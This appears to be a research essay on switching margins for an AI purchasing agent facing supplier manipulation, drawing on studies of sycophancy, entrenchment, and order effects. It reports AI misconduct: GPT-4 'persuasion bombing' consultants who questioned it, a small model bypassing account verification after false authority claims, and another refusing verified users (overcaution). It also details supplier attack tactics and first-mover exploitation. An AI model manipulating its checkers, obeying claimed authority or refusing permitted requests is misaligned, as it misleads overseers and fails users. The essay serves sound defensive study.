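Now suppose the agent got the same scores from two brochures, with the typical error of 4.2 points used earlier. The suppliers look just as close, but there is about an 8% chance that B is better by more than 5 points. If the agent later learned exactly how good both were, then without a margin it would switch whenever B turned out to be better, and would gain about 1.2 points per order on average. With a margin of 5, it would switch only in that 8% of cases, and the average gain would fall to about 0.5 points.

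Even with perfectly accurate scores, the margin can leave the company up to 5 points worse off on every order. Biased scores can raise the loss above the margin. If the agent always overrates A by 10 points, it will keep A until B is really better by more than 15.

This weakens one of the arguments for the defence. Manipulating a near-tie does real harm only if the suppliers differ more than their scores suggest, and in that case keeping the wrong supplier does real harm too. If A and B are equally good, the company loses nothing whether a manipulator causes a switch or a margin prevents one. A defender can't assume that suppliers with close scores differ greatly when B is attacking but only slightly when the agent is mistaken.

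### Models that settle early and don't recover

An agent usually has the least information when it makes its first decision, so options that look nearly equal early on are likely to differ more than they appear to. Language models also tend to make their first decision too soon.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 tasks, such as writing a short program or solving a maths problem. In one version, a single message contained all the information needed. In another, a simulated user revealed it one piece at a time, and the models scored 39% lower on average. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, the models did about 95% as well as with the original wording, so the change in wording explains little of the drop.

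The models often filled gaps with guesses, offered a full solution and then built on it as more information arrived. In coding and maths, they scored 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This comparison is only suggestive, since the researchers didn't control when the models answered, and the tasks they answered early may have differed in other ways.

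In a further test, after the information had come out piece by piece, the user repeated all of it in a final message and the model tried once more. GPT-4o averaged 77 across four kinds of task, compared with 59 without the final message and 91 when it saw the same information listed with no conversation before it. The earlier conversation lowered its score by 14 points even though the final message contained everything it needed.

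These models date from 2025 or earlier. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and then edited the finished conversations. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its last answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, this raised the score by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

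The damage was concentrated in certain conversations and replies. Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than it did with a single message, and replaced one earlier reply at a time. In 64% of them, replacing at least one reply improved the result. That figure probably overstates the harm, because they could try about six replies per conversation and some improvements may have come from chance. It still suggests that one early reply can spoil an outcome while most of the others make no difference. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes how this happens in maths problems, where a detail a model invents early on can carry through the conversation and lead to a wrong final answer.

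*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the view that early assumptions are simply errors. A model with incomplete instructions has to act, and a provisional answer that would suit a typical user is often more helpful than another question. A purchasing agent likewise can't wait for perfect information while the company runs out of boxes. The harm comes from treating the provisional choice as settled, which a switching margin does unless the choice is marked as provisional.

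Models don't always act on contrary evidence they notice. In *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, models had to say whether new information weakened a conclusion and whether the conclusion still held. With one kind of contrary evidence, GPT-5-mini recognised the weakening in 95% of cases but answered the second question correctly in only 20%. The least affected model almost never wrongly kept its earlier answer. An agent with GPT-5-mini's fault might record that an inspection had counted against A and still leave A's score unchanged.

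Unsuccessful work can also make an agent less likely to change its strategy. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had agents answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. Before some of the searches, they added a record of ten steps spent on an approach that failed. Compared with a neutral record of the same length, this reduced Claude Opus 5's likelihood of changing its search strategy by 15 percentage points and Qwen3-Next's by 64, but the difference was 8 points or less for six of the nine models tested. The effect did not detectably depend on whether the record described the work as the agent's own or somebody else's. The attachment to a displayed answer that Kumaran and colleagues measured did depend on this attribution, so the two effects may have different causes.

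### Reasoning that strengthens the starting view

An agent that reasons for longer has more chances to notice a mistake, but it may instead find more reasons to support its first impression. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure this tendency even when nobody knows the right answer.

Their measure uses the *martingale property* of rational belief. Suppose you think there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a new forecast is due tonight. The forecast may raise or lower your estimate, but you should expect it to average 70%. If you expected it to rise to 80%, you should already believe 80%. The starting belief alone should therefore not predict which way a belief will move on average.

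He and colleagues checked this by fitting a straight line to many cases:

change in belief = constant + M × starting belief + error

M, the Martingale Score, should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means reasoning tends to push beliefs further in the direction they already leaned. With a score of 0.1, for example, a belief that starts at 80% moves up by 4 points more, on average, than one that starts at 40%.

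The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting real events, judging opinions from the ChangeMyView forum, and deciding whether a scientific conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o also acted as an outside observer, reading each model's reasoning and estimating after every step how likely the proposed answer was.

When a single model reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and prompt. The three negative scores all came from paper reviews. The average absolute value was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are for one step, so the effect can build up. If updates balance out at 50% and the score is 0.1, a belief of 60% that A is better grows to about 66% after five steps without any new evidence. Telling the model in the prompt that it might be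 wrong only lowered the average score from 0.075 to 0.072.

He and colleagues found that higher Martingale Scores went with worse forecasts. The opposite should hold if a positive score meant only that a model's first estimates were too cautious and it was right to move further from 50% as it reasoned. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Step-by-step forecasts scored slightly below 0.25 when the Martingale Score was near zero and above 0.25 when it was around 0.04.

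That is a correlation across set-ups, so it doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the poor forecasts. Reasoning still moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. For the paper reviews, the researchers found no link between entrenchment and accuracy, which they attribute to noise in conferences' decisions. They tested only how models reason without new outside evidence.

For a purchasing agent, the margin can add to a bias already in the scores. If the agent reconsiders A at length before each comparison, its reasoning may raise A's score, and B then has to overcome both that increase and the margin. Choosing a supplier also involves judgment, as the opinion questions did, and the bias on those questions was nearly three times as large as in forecasting.

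### When a person tries to correct the agent

The purchasing manager could question the agent's choice. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried this with GPT-4. The consultants had to recommend which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers, from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick, recorded all 4,339 prompts and classified GPT-4's replies.

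When consultants asked GPT-4 to justify or clarify a recommendation, it first gave more supporting statistics. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the recommendation. Under further questioning, it combined appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and warn that a person checking the model may accept its answer because they have been persuaded or worn down.

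This looks like the opposite of Dutta and Moharir's finding that GPT-4o abandoned about half its verdicts under challenge. The kind of challenge may explain the difference. Those judges were told that the other answer was better, whereas many of the consultants asked GPT-4 to explain its own answer, which invites a defence. GPT-4 is also a much older model, and Walsh doesn't compare its replies with those of a model that had been right. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244, perhaps because only some of them tried to check the output.

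The study is still relevant to thresholds, because a person has to consider the arguments that the agent refuses to weigh. If the manager asks the agent why it prefers A, it may give a well-written case for A based on the same mistaken facts. The manager would learn more by looking at the two offers without the agent's help.

### How one decision shapes the next

So far, a wrong choice has cost the company the difference between two suppliers on each order. It may cost more if later decisions build on it. Legal scholars have studied this problem because courts that follow precedent build each decision on earlier ones.

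Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* describes three ways the path to a decision can affect the outcome. In one of them, *increasing returns*, each step in one direction makes the next more likely. A court that follows a precedent gives later courts another case to follow. Similarly, if the company buys A's boxes, it may then buy shelves, labels and a packing machine that fit them. A's boxes then become the better choice for this company, even if B's would have been better at the start.

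In *evolutionary* path dependence, a system changes in occasional bursts, and each change has to start from what already exists. For example, a company whose packing machine takes only supplier A's box sizes will look for another supplier that can match those sizes rather than the best box on the market.

In *sequencing*, the result depends on the order in which alternatives come up. A switching margin can produce this effect by itself. Suppose the current supplier, A, scores 71, the margin is 5, and two new suppliers scoring 77 and 81 make offers. If the lower-scoring offer comes first, the agent switches to it and then rejects the other, which would need more than 82. If the higher-scoring offer comes first, the agent accepts it and keeps that supplier.

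A decision is harder to undo when more depends on it. Bell, in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, uses "embeddedness" for the number of other parts of the law that depend on a rule. A company can replace the boxes at little cost after one order, but replacing them is much harder once it has bought the packing machine. Each week of delay can therefore make a mistake more expensive to correct. Eventually the agent may be right to keep A because of the real cost of switching, and its records will no longer show that the original choice was wrong.

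*The Path Dependence of the Law* adds that precedent may make courts less likely to notice that conditions have changed. A judge who sees nothing new in a case can apply the old rule without justifying it again. A reopening test has the same weakness. An agent that stops most messages before scoring them saves effort and avoids manipulation, but it also compares the suppliers less often. The average delays in the first table are measured in comparisons, so they last more weeks when the agent compares less often.

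Hathaway concludes that courts should consider following precedent less strictly where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. The argument likewise counts against switching margins only in some cases. A margin does the most damage where a weakly supported first choice leads to many later ones.

### The first-mover problem

An attacker can exploit this by acting before the agent has chosen. B then needs a push of just over 1 point to win the order, instead of the 6 it would need once A was the incumbent. A supplier that knows about the margin will therefore make its pitch early, and a wider margin gives it more reason to.

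If B wins this way, the margin helps B keep the order. Suppose the effect of B's message wears off and A is better by 1 point. With a typical error of 4.2 points, a fresh comparison has a 59% chance of returning the order to A if there is no margin, but only a 17% chance if the margin is 5. A's chances are worse still if the agent saved a false claim from B's message. An agent that saves its facts after the first decision and uses them for all later scoring will repeat the false claim each time, and a claim that is already saved never has to pass the reopening test.

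Current models can be influenced at this stage. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the first page of search results always contained the same three documents, one supporting a wrong answer, one the right answer and one neutral. The agent could take three actions, each either searching or opening a document. The researchers changed only whether the wrong or the right document came first. Putting the wrong one first raised the share of wrong answers by 26 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 for MiniMax M2.5. The effect was statistically detectable in nine of the ten models.

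When the models instead received the full text of all the evidence at once, the order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. The two versions differed in more than document order, so the comparison isn't exact. But the results suggest that the danger is greatest when an agent gathers its own information and can stop before it has seen everything, such as a purchasing agent browsing suppliers' websites.

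The models also went wrong in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document, but it did in 43% of the trials where it didn't open it. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document almost every time and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those trials. Making sure an agent reads every offer before choosing might therefore remove most of the first mover's advantage for an agent like Opus 5, but it wouldn't be enough for one like GPT-5.6 Sol.

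A margin adds the same 5 points to the agent's first choice whether that choice was careful or manipulated. The value of the defence therefore depends on how the agent made its first decision. The margin protects a good decision if the agent compared all the offers on checked facts, but if the agent chose the first supplier whose website it opened, the margin preserves a choice determined by chance or by an attacker.

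### Errors without a threshold

An agent without a margin also keeps making mistakes. If one supplier is really better by 1 unit, the agent picks the worse one in 16% of comparisons, however many times it has chosen correctly before. An agent with a margin of 2 units corrects a wrong choice more slowly, but once it has the better supplier, it switches back by chance in only about 0.1% of comparisons.

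The next table shows the effect over 20 orders. The agent makes a fresh comparison before every order after the first, and receives no messages after its first choice. In the middle column, the agent makes its first choice from ordinary scores, so it starts with the worse supplier 16% of the time. In the last column, an attacker has made it start with the worse supplier.

| Margin h | Orders to the worse supplier, ordinary first choice | Orders to the worse supplier, manipulated first choice |
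|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 16.2 |

After an ordinary first choice, every margin in the table does better than no margin, even though each one delays corrections. A margin of 1 helps even after a manipulated choice, because the agent soon switches away and rarely returns. Wider margins make a manipulated choice much more harmful. With a margin of 3, the attacker keeps about 16 of the 20 orders after influencing only the first. All these figures assume new errors at each decision, and errors that persisted would make the wider margins look worse.

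Without a margin, an agent's choice can also depend on which supplier writes last. Suppose A scores 71 and B scores 70. If a message from B raises its score to 72, B leads. If A replies with a message that raises its own score to 73, A leads again, and the order goes to whichever supplier writes just before the agent places it. Models seem to give recent messages extra weight. When Laban and colleagues had models summarise documents that arrived over eight turns, 20% of the citations in the final summary were to documents from the last turn, compared with 8% each for those from the second and third. Models in the moral-advice experiments showed a similar preference for the latest argument.

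An agent without a switching margin can still be influenced by its past. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that a language model's final estimates could differ when it received the same observations in a different order. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for the same task, always reached the same final state regardless of the order.

A threshold shifts an advantage from the last speaker to the first. This can benefit the company, which knows when the first decision will happen and can prepare by collecting every offer, checking the facts and having a person review the result. Without a threshold, the agent would need the same care before every order, since any message could decide it. But if the company lets its agent make the first choice quickly, assuming it can change its mind later, it gets a hasty choice that the threshold makes harder to reverse.

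## Choosing the margin, its expiry and its exceptions

A narrow margin lets manipulated switches through, and a wide one blocks corrections. To balance the two, Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, gives each kind of mistake its own cost. Bui's formula assumes equal numbers of mistaken and valid complaints, but it extends easily to other mixtures:

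expected loss per challenge = q × F × W + (1 − q) × (1 − H) × M

Here q is the chance that the incumbent is the better choice when a challenge arrives. F is the chance that the agent switches when the incumbent is better, and H is the chance that it switches when the incumbent is worse. W is the harm from a wrong switch, and M is the harm from a missed correction. A wider margin lowers both F and H, so the first part of the loss falls and the second part rises.

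The company can measure F and H by challenging decisions whose right answer it already knows. It can estimate q by having a person check a sample of challenged decisions, and the two costs from prices and delivery records. The best margin depends heavily on how persuasive the next attacker will be, which the company can't measure.

Suppose the agent is right in 80% of challenged decisions and both mistakes cost the same. The better supplier is always better by 1 unit, where a unit is the typical error in the difference between the scores. When A is better, supplier B's message carries a push of b, and when B is better, its message is honest. The loss is then lowest when the margin is

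h = b/2 + ln(qW / ((1 − q)M)) / (2 − b)

because at that measured lead, switching and staying have the same expected cost. The table gives the number of mistakes per 100 challenges. An agent that never switched would make 20.

| Push b | Best margin | Mistakes with no margin | Mistakes with the best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 16 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 28 | 15 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 43 | 19 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 58 | 20 |

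The best margin grows faster than the push, because a larger push makes the scores less informative. At a push of 1.5, the agent does about as well by never switching, and at 2, a manipulated lead is indistinguishable from a real one. Reducing the push from 1 to 0.5, perhaps by scoring only checked facts, prevents about four more mistakes per 100, which no adjustment of the margin could do.

### A break-even point from the judge data

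Dutta and Moharir argued with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini after the models gave their verdicts, and the results provide real values for q, F and H. The first verdicts matched human preference 68% of the time. When challenged, the models flipped 45% of their right verdicts and 54% of their wrong ones.

Out of 100 verdicts, then, about 31 right ones became wrong (68 × 0.45) and about 17 wrong ones became right (32 × 0.54). A complete freeze, which never lets a verdict change, would have prevented both the 31 new errors and the 17 corrections, leaving 68 verdicts right instead of about 55.

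Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the general rule. If the two mistakes cost the same, challenges improve accuracy only when the share of right first answers is below

H / (H + F)

For the judges, that is 0.54 / 0.99, or about 55%. A freeze helps above that figure and does harm below it. This can change if one kind of error is worse than the other. At 68% accuracy, the freeze stops helping once a missed correction is about 1.8 times as bad as a wrong switch.

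These figures come from a stress test in which every challenge opposed the first verdict. In the counterbalanced test, agreement with human preference fell only from 63.7% to 60.5% after the claim about experts, and didn't fall at all after the other two kinds of challenge. A freeze would have kept at most about three more verdicts per 100 in agreement with human preference.

Ordinary disagreement may be weak evidence of who is right. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied real conversations where an AI assistant had disputed a user's belief. Users who replied pushed back 19% of the time when a language model judged the assistant's position correct, and 24% when it judged the position incorrect. If an assistant is right in 80% of such disputes, it is still right in about 76% of those where the user pushes back. A supplier that wants an order has even more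 reason to object regardless of the facts.

Lee's experiments are evidence against freezing. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and a user then doubted the answer without giving a reason. The models could write either a shorter or a longer reply before answering again. A token is a word or part of a word. The first three rows below cover school science questions.

| Model and longest reply | First answers right | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
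|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 86% | 3.6% | 21% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 86% | 3.6% | 50% | 93% |
| OLMo-2 7B, 1,024 tokens | 77% | 13% | 37% | 74% |
| GPT-4o judges | 68% | 45% | 54% | 55% |

With room to reason, Qwen3-4B corrected more than twice as many of its mistakes and lost no more of its right answers. The user's challenge raised its accuracy by 3.9 points, so freezing its first answers would have forfeited that gain, even though 86% of them were right. A company should therefore let its agent reason fully before measuring F and H, or it may choose a margin that suits an agent with too little room to reason. However, the user who challenged the model offered no false evidence, and a supplier probably would.

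### Lessons from mobile phones

Mobile networks have used switching margins for years. A phone regularly measures the signals from nearby cells, the areas served by different antennas. It requests a switch when a neighbour's signal has exceeded the current one by a margin for a minimum period, the *time-to-trigger*. If the phone switches too readily, it may return to the first cell within a second, which engineers call a ping-pong. If it waits too long, the signal may become so weak that the connection fails.

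*Data-Driven Cellular Mobility Management via Bayesian Optimization and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured this trade-off in a simulation of 30 cells in central London. It compared two standard settings with settings that an optimisation program chose separately for each cell. The table shows the results at walking pace, as shares of handovers. A difference of 3 decibels (dB) means roughly twice the power.

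| Setting | Ping-pongs | Lost connections |
|---|---|---|
| Slow: 3 dB margin for 480 milliseconds | 48.8% | 7.4% |
| Fast: −1 dB margin for 40 milliseconds | 75.3% | 0% |
| Chosen for each cell | 56.4% | 0% |

Which of the two standard settings is better depends on how bad a lost connection is compared with a ping-pong. By simple arithmetic, the fast setting does less total harm if a lost connection is more than about 3.6 times as bad. The optimisation program weighted a lost connection nine times as heavily as a ping-pong, and it found settings that lost no connections and caused a quarter fewer ping-pongs than the fast setting.

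The results also depended on which failures the program counted. When it minimised only failures during handovers, those fell to zero, but 4.8% of connections failed at other times because phones stayed too long with a weak signal. A purchasing agent tuned only to avoid bad switches could look equally successful while the company kept buying bad boxes.

A setting that works in one situation can fail in another. *Data-Driven Design of 3GPP Handover Parameters with Bayesian Optimization and Transfer Learning* (Benzaghta, Ammar and colleagues, 2025) reports that settings tuned for people walking at 3 km/h caused eight times as many ping-pongs at 30 km/h as settings tuned for that speed. A margin tuned for buying packaging, where offers change once a year, may likewise work badly for buying airline tickets.

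Even for one phone, the best margin can change from moment to moment. *Dynamic Optimization of Generalized Least Squares Handover Algorithms* (2012) found that as the phone approached the edge of its cell, where near-ties are common, the best margin grew under one objective but shrank under another.

Engineers also use errors to adjust the margin. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025) sorts failures between each pair of cells into early and late ones. If a phone loses its connection just after moving and reconnects to the old cell, the margin was too small. If it loses its connection before moving and reconnects to the new cell, the margin was too large. A company could keep a similar record of how often its agent switched suppliers and soon switched back, and how often a supplier failed before the agent left it.

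However, that record would fill slowly, because a company may never learn that the supplier it rejected was better, whereas a phone detects a lost connection within seconds. The phone masts in these studies also don't manipulate the measurement.

A company could copy the time-to-trigger by requiring B to lead in two comparisons in a row. With a margin of 1 unit, this rule performs almost the same as a margin of 2 with a single comparison. If A is better by 0.1, noise alone causes a switch after about 62 comparisons on average, compared with 56 for the wider margin. If B is better by 1, both rules switch after about six. If every message carries a push of 1, both fail after about seven. The second comparison filters out brief errors, but B can get past it by repeating its message.

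### Margins that expire

The reasons for a decision become outdated. If the chance that A is still the better supplier falls from 80% to 60%, the best margin in the formula above, assuming no push, falls from 0.7 to 0.2 units. A company could allow for this by letting a 5-point margin shrink by 1 point a month. If A is really better by 1 point, B needs a push of just over 6 points to replace it at the start, just over 3 after three months and just over 1 after five.

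An attacker in B's position could wait until the sixth month, when the margin has gone, to send its best message. The incumbent could abuse the rule too. If every rejected challenge restarted the clock, A could keep its margin forever by having a friendly firm send hopeless offers. The clock should therefore start only after a full comparison of the suppliers, and there should be another full comparison when it runs out, so that the choice doesn't depend on whichever message arrives next.

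Another weakness of a shrinking margin is that it is widest when the agent knows least. A margin that started small and grew as A delivered good boxes would follow the evidence more closely, but it would leave the agent exposed in the days after its first choice, when B is most likely to object.

The company could supplement the calendar with a *blind review*, in which a fresh copy of the model compares the current offers side by side without seeing the suppliers' names or which one is the incumbent. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, hiding a model's earlier answer removed much of its tendency to keep that answer. Kim and Khashabi likewise advise users who want to correct a model to start a new session and present the disagreement as a comparison.

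A blind review still needs a margin, or noise alone could decide a near-tie. The reviewer doesn't need to know about the margin, because the program can apply it to the finished scores. The main drawback is the work of gathering fresh facts, which is necessary because a review that reuses the old record will repeat any false claim in it. If B knows the review date, it can publish flattering articles the week before, so the company should choose the date at random.

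### Margins that a decision has to earn

A margin does most harm when it protects a hasty choice, so the agent could grant one only after a proper first decision. Bui's method, Thinking-in-Bets, works somewhat like this. Before the agent reads any feedback, it writes a private list of the main claims behind its work, the evidence for each, and how confident it is in each. Its response to a complaint then depends on that list:

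| Recorded confidence in the claim | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check the complaint and revise only if the check finds an error |
| Below 50% | Ask a question before changing anything | Fix the part in question and keep the rest |

Bui, who works at Google, tested the method on five Gemini models. In one set of tasks, users wrongly criticised finished code. Without the list, the models then broke between 9% and 28% of the requirements the code already met, but with it they broke almost none. On hard exam questions, the weakest model's final accuracy rose from 28% to 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 59%. The strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, did slightly worse with the list when reviewing professional reports, though that test had only 20 scenarios. Writing the same list after reading the complaint gave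 very little of the benefit.

The list can also protect work too early. Bui warns that writing one on every turn may tie an agent to an unfinished draft, so in longer coding sessions the agent wrote one only when a quick check showed that it was unsure. A purchasing agent that has read two of five offers has only a draft decision, so its leading supplier shouldn't receive any margin yet.

Confidence alone is a poor way to decide which choices to protect. Lee altered models' internal activity to try to make them keep their first answer when a predictor judged it correct. For Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while a perfect predictor would have raised it by 6.9. It seems safer to make the margin depend on steps that software can confirm, such as scoring every offer and checking each price at its source.

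This rule slows the first decision, and urgent orders may have to go without its protection. The agent might also claim to have made checks that it hasn't, so the program should look for the documents themselves. B could keep the first comparison from ever finishing by sending a late offer or a new question every day. A closing date for offers prevents this.

### Smaller margins for safer moves

The margin can be smaller when a switch is easier to reverse. Suppose B offers a trial order that the company can cancel after a month, so a mistaken switch costs less than it would under a yearly contract. If it costs a quarter as much as a missed correction, the best margin in the earlier example falls from 0.7 units to zero without a push, and from 1.9 to 0.5 with a push of 1.

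The same reasoning supports a small margin for moves towards caution, such as delaying an order while somebody checks a safety report. But if the agent can delay at a lead of 1 point and needs a lead of 5 to resume, it may spend much of its time waiting while the company runs out of boxes. A rival that can't win the order could still raise weak doubts to stop A from getting it. A time limit on each delay would reduce the damage.

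B might also call its offer a trial when the small print makes it hard to leave. The company should therefore decide which contract terms count as reversible and have the program check for them.

The company can also reduce the margins only so far, because the margin for moving from A to B and the margin for moving back must add up to more than zero. With −1 dB in both directions, as in the fast handover setting, a phone between two almost equal signals meets the condition for leaving whichever cell it is in. An agent with negative margins could likewise switch back and forth between two unchanged offers.

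### Referral and exemptions

When B leads by less than the margin, the agent could ask the purchasing manager instead of automatically keeping A. The manager could then approve real improvements that fall short of the margin, but this could take a lot of their time. If A is better by 0.4 points and the typical error in the difference is 4.2, B will appear to lead by between 0 and 5 points in about 36% of comparisons, even without a push. If the agent asks only about leads of 3 to 5 points, it will refer about 11% of comparisons.

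B can exploit referral by sending enough borderline messages to tire the manager, or by using the agent to pass its sales pitch to a person. The company could limit each supplier to one referral per contract, and show the manager the checked facts without the supplier's message. A should keep the order while the manager decides, because otherwise B could gain just by causing a delay.

Some instructions should be exempt from the margin. If the purchasing manager tells the agent to stop an order, the agent should stop it without asking whether the reason is worth 5 points. The same applies when the manager corrects a fact or a scoring weight. Applying the margin to these instructions would make it harder for the people responsible for the agent to correct its mistakes.

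The safety of the exemption depends on how reliably the system recognises the manager. In the customer-support experiment of Basta and colleagues, the small model Ministral 3B changed accounts without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those cases followed a claim of authority. A model can also be too strict, as Ministral 8B was when it refused about half the requests from users whom the system had verified. The ordering software can avoid both failures by checking the manager's login and carrying out the instruction itself. A message that merely claims to come from the manager should count as an ordinary message.

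Attackers can steal logins, so the exemption should be no broader than necessary. Any authorised employee might be allowed to pause an order, because a wrongful pause usually does limited harm. Sending the order to a new supplier could require a second person's approval, so that B couldn't avoid the margin with one stolen password.

### A test before deployment

All these settings depend on F and H, and a single accuracy figure can obscure both. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, a blunt assertion changed far more answers than a neutral suggestion. Yet the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers lost by similar amounts in the two cases (17 and 15 points). *Certainty robustness* (2026) separates justified from unjustified changes of answer, and *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) uses one index for stubbornness and another for giving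 in to the user.

A company could test its own agent with a fuller version of the experiment proposed earlier for researchers:

1. Collect past decisions whose right answer is now known. Set the agent up so that its incumbent is right in half of them and wrong in the other half, and include plenty of near-ties.
2. Challenge every decision. Use the same wording for misleading and corrective challenges in one set. In a second set, give each correction a fact the agent can check, and each misleading challenge a false claim of the same kind.
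3. As a control, ask the agent to reconsider without suggesting an answer, as many times as the challenger writes.
4. Repeat the challenges up to 20 times, first from a fixed script and then with an attacker who reads each reply.
5. Run everything with several margins, including zero, and let the agent finish its reasoning each time.
6. Record what the agent actually orders. Report the right decisions lost and the wrong decisions corrected separately, for each margin and each size of score gap.

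The first step differs from the method of Basta and colleagues, who kept only questions that a model had answered the same way four times. This filter makes the results cleaner but removes many of the close decisions that a margin is meant to handle.

In their control, a neutral request to double-check changed 0% to 21% of right answers and 3% to 40% of wrong ones, depending on the model. Without this control, a company might blame persuasion for changes that any second look would have caused.

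The attacker in the fourth step has to adapt after the first refusal, as a real supplier would, because a fixed script may make repetition look harmless. When Basta and colleagues scripted challenges that grew stronger each turn, the models were still most likely to give in at the first challenge in 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and correctness.

The company, not a language model playing the customer, should also choose which decisions to challenge. The main simulated user in Huang's study pushed back after 21% of the assistant's correct objections and 49% of its incorrect ones, so its complaints were a much better sign of error than those of real people. If the assistant were right 80% of the time, only about 63% of the simulated complaints would oppose a correct position, compared with 76% of the real ones. A margin based on simulated complaints would probably be too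 narrow.

A measured rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way with 100 challenges of each kind, and by about 5 with 400. Rare failures need more trials, because the true flip rate could be as high as 1% even if no right decision flips in 300 independent attempts.

The company can then put the measured rates and its own values of q, W and M into the expected-loss formula and pick the margin with the lowest expected loss. It should confirm the choice on challenges it set aside, because when many margins are tested on the same challenges, the best score may be due to luck.
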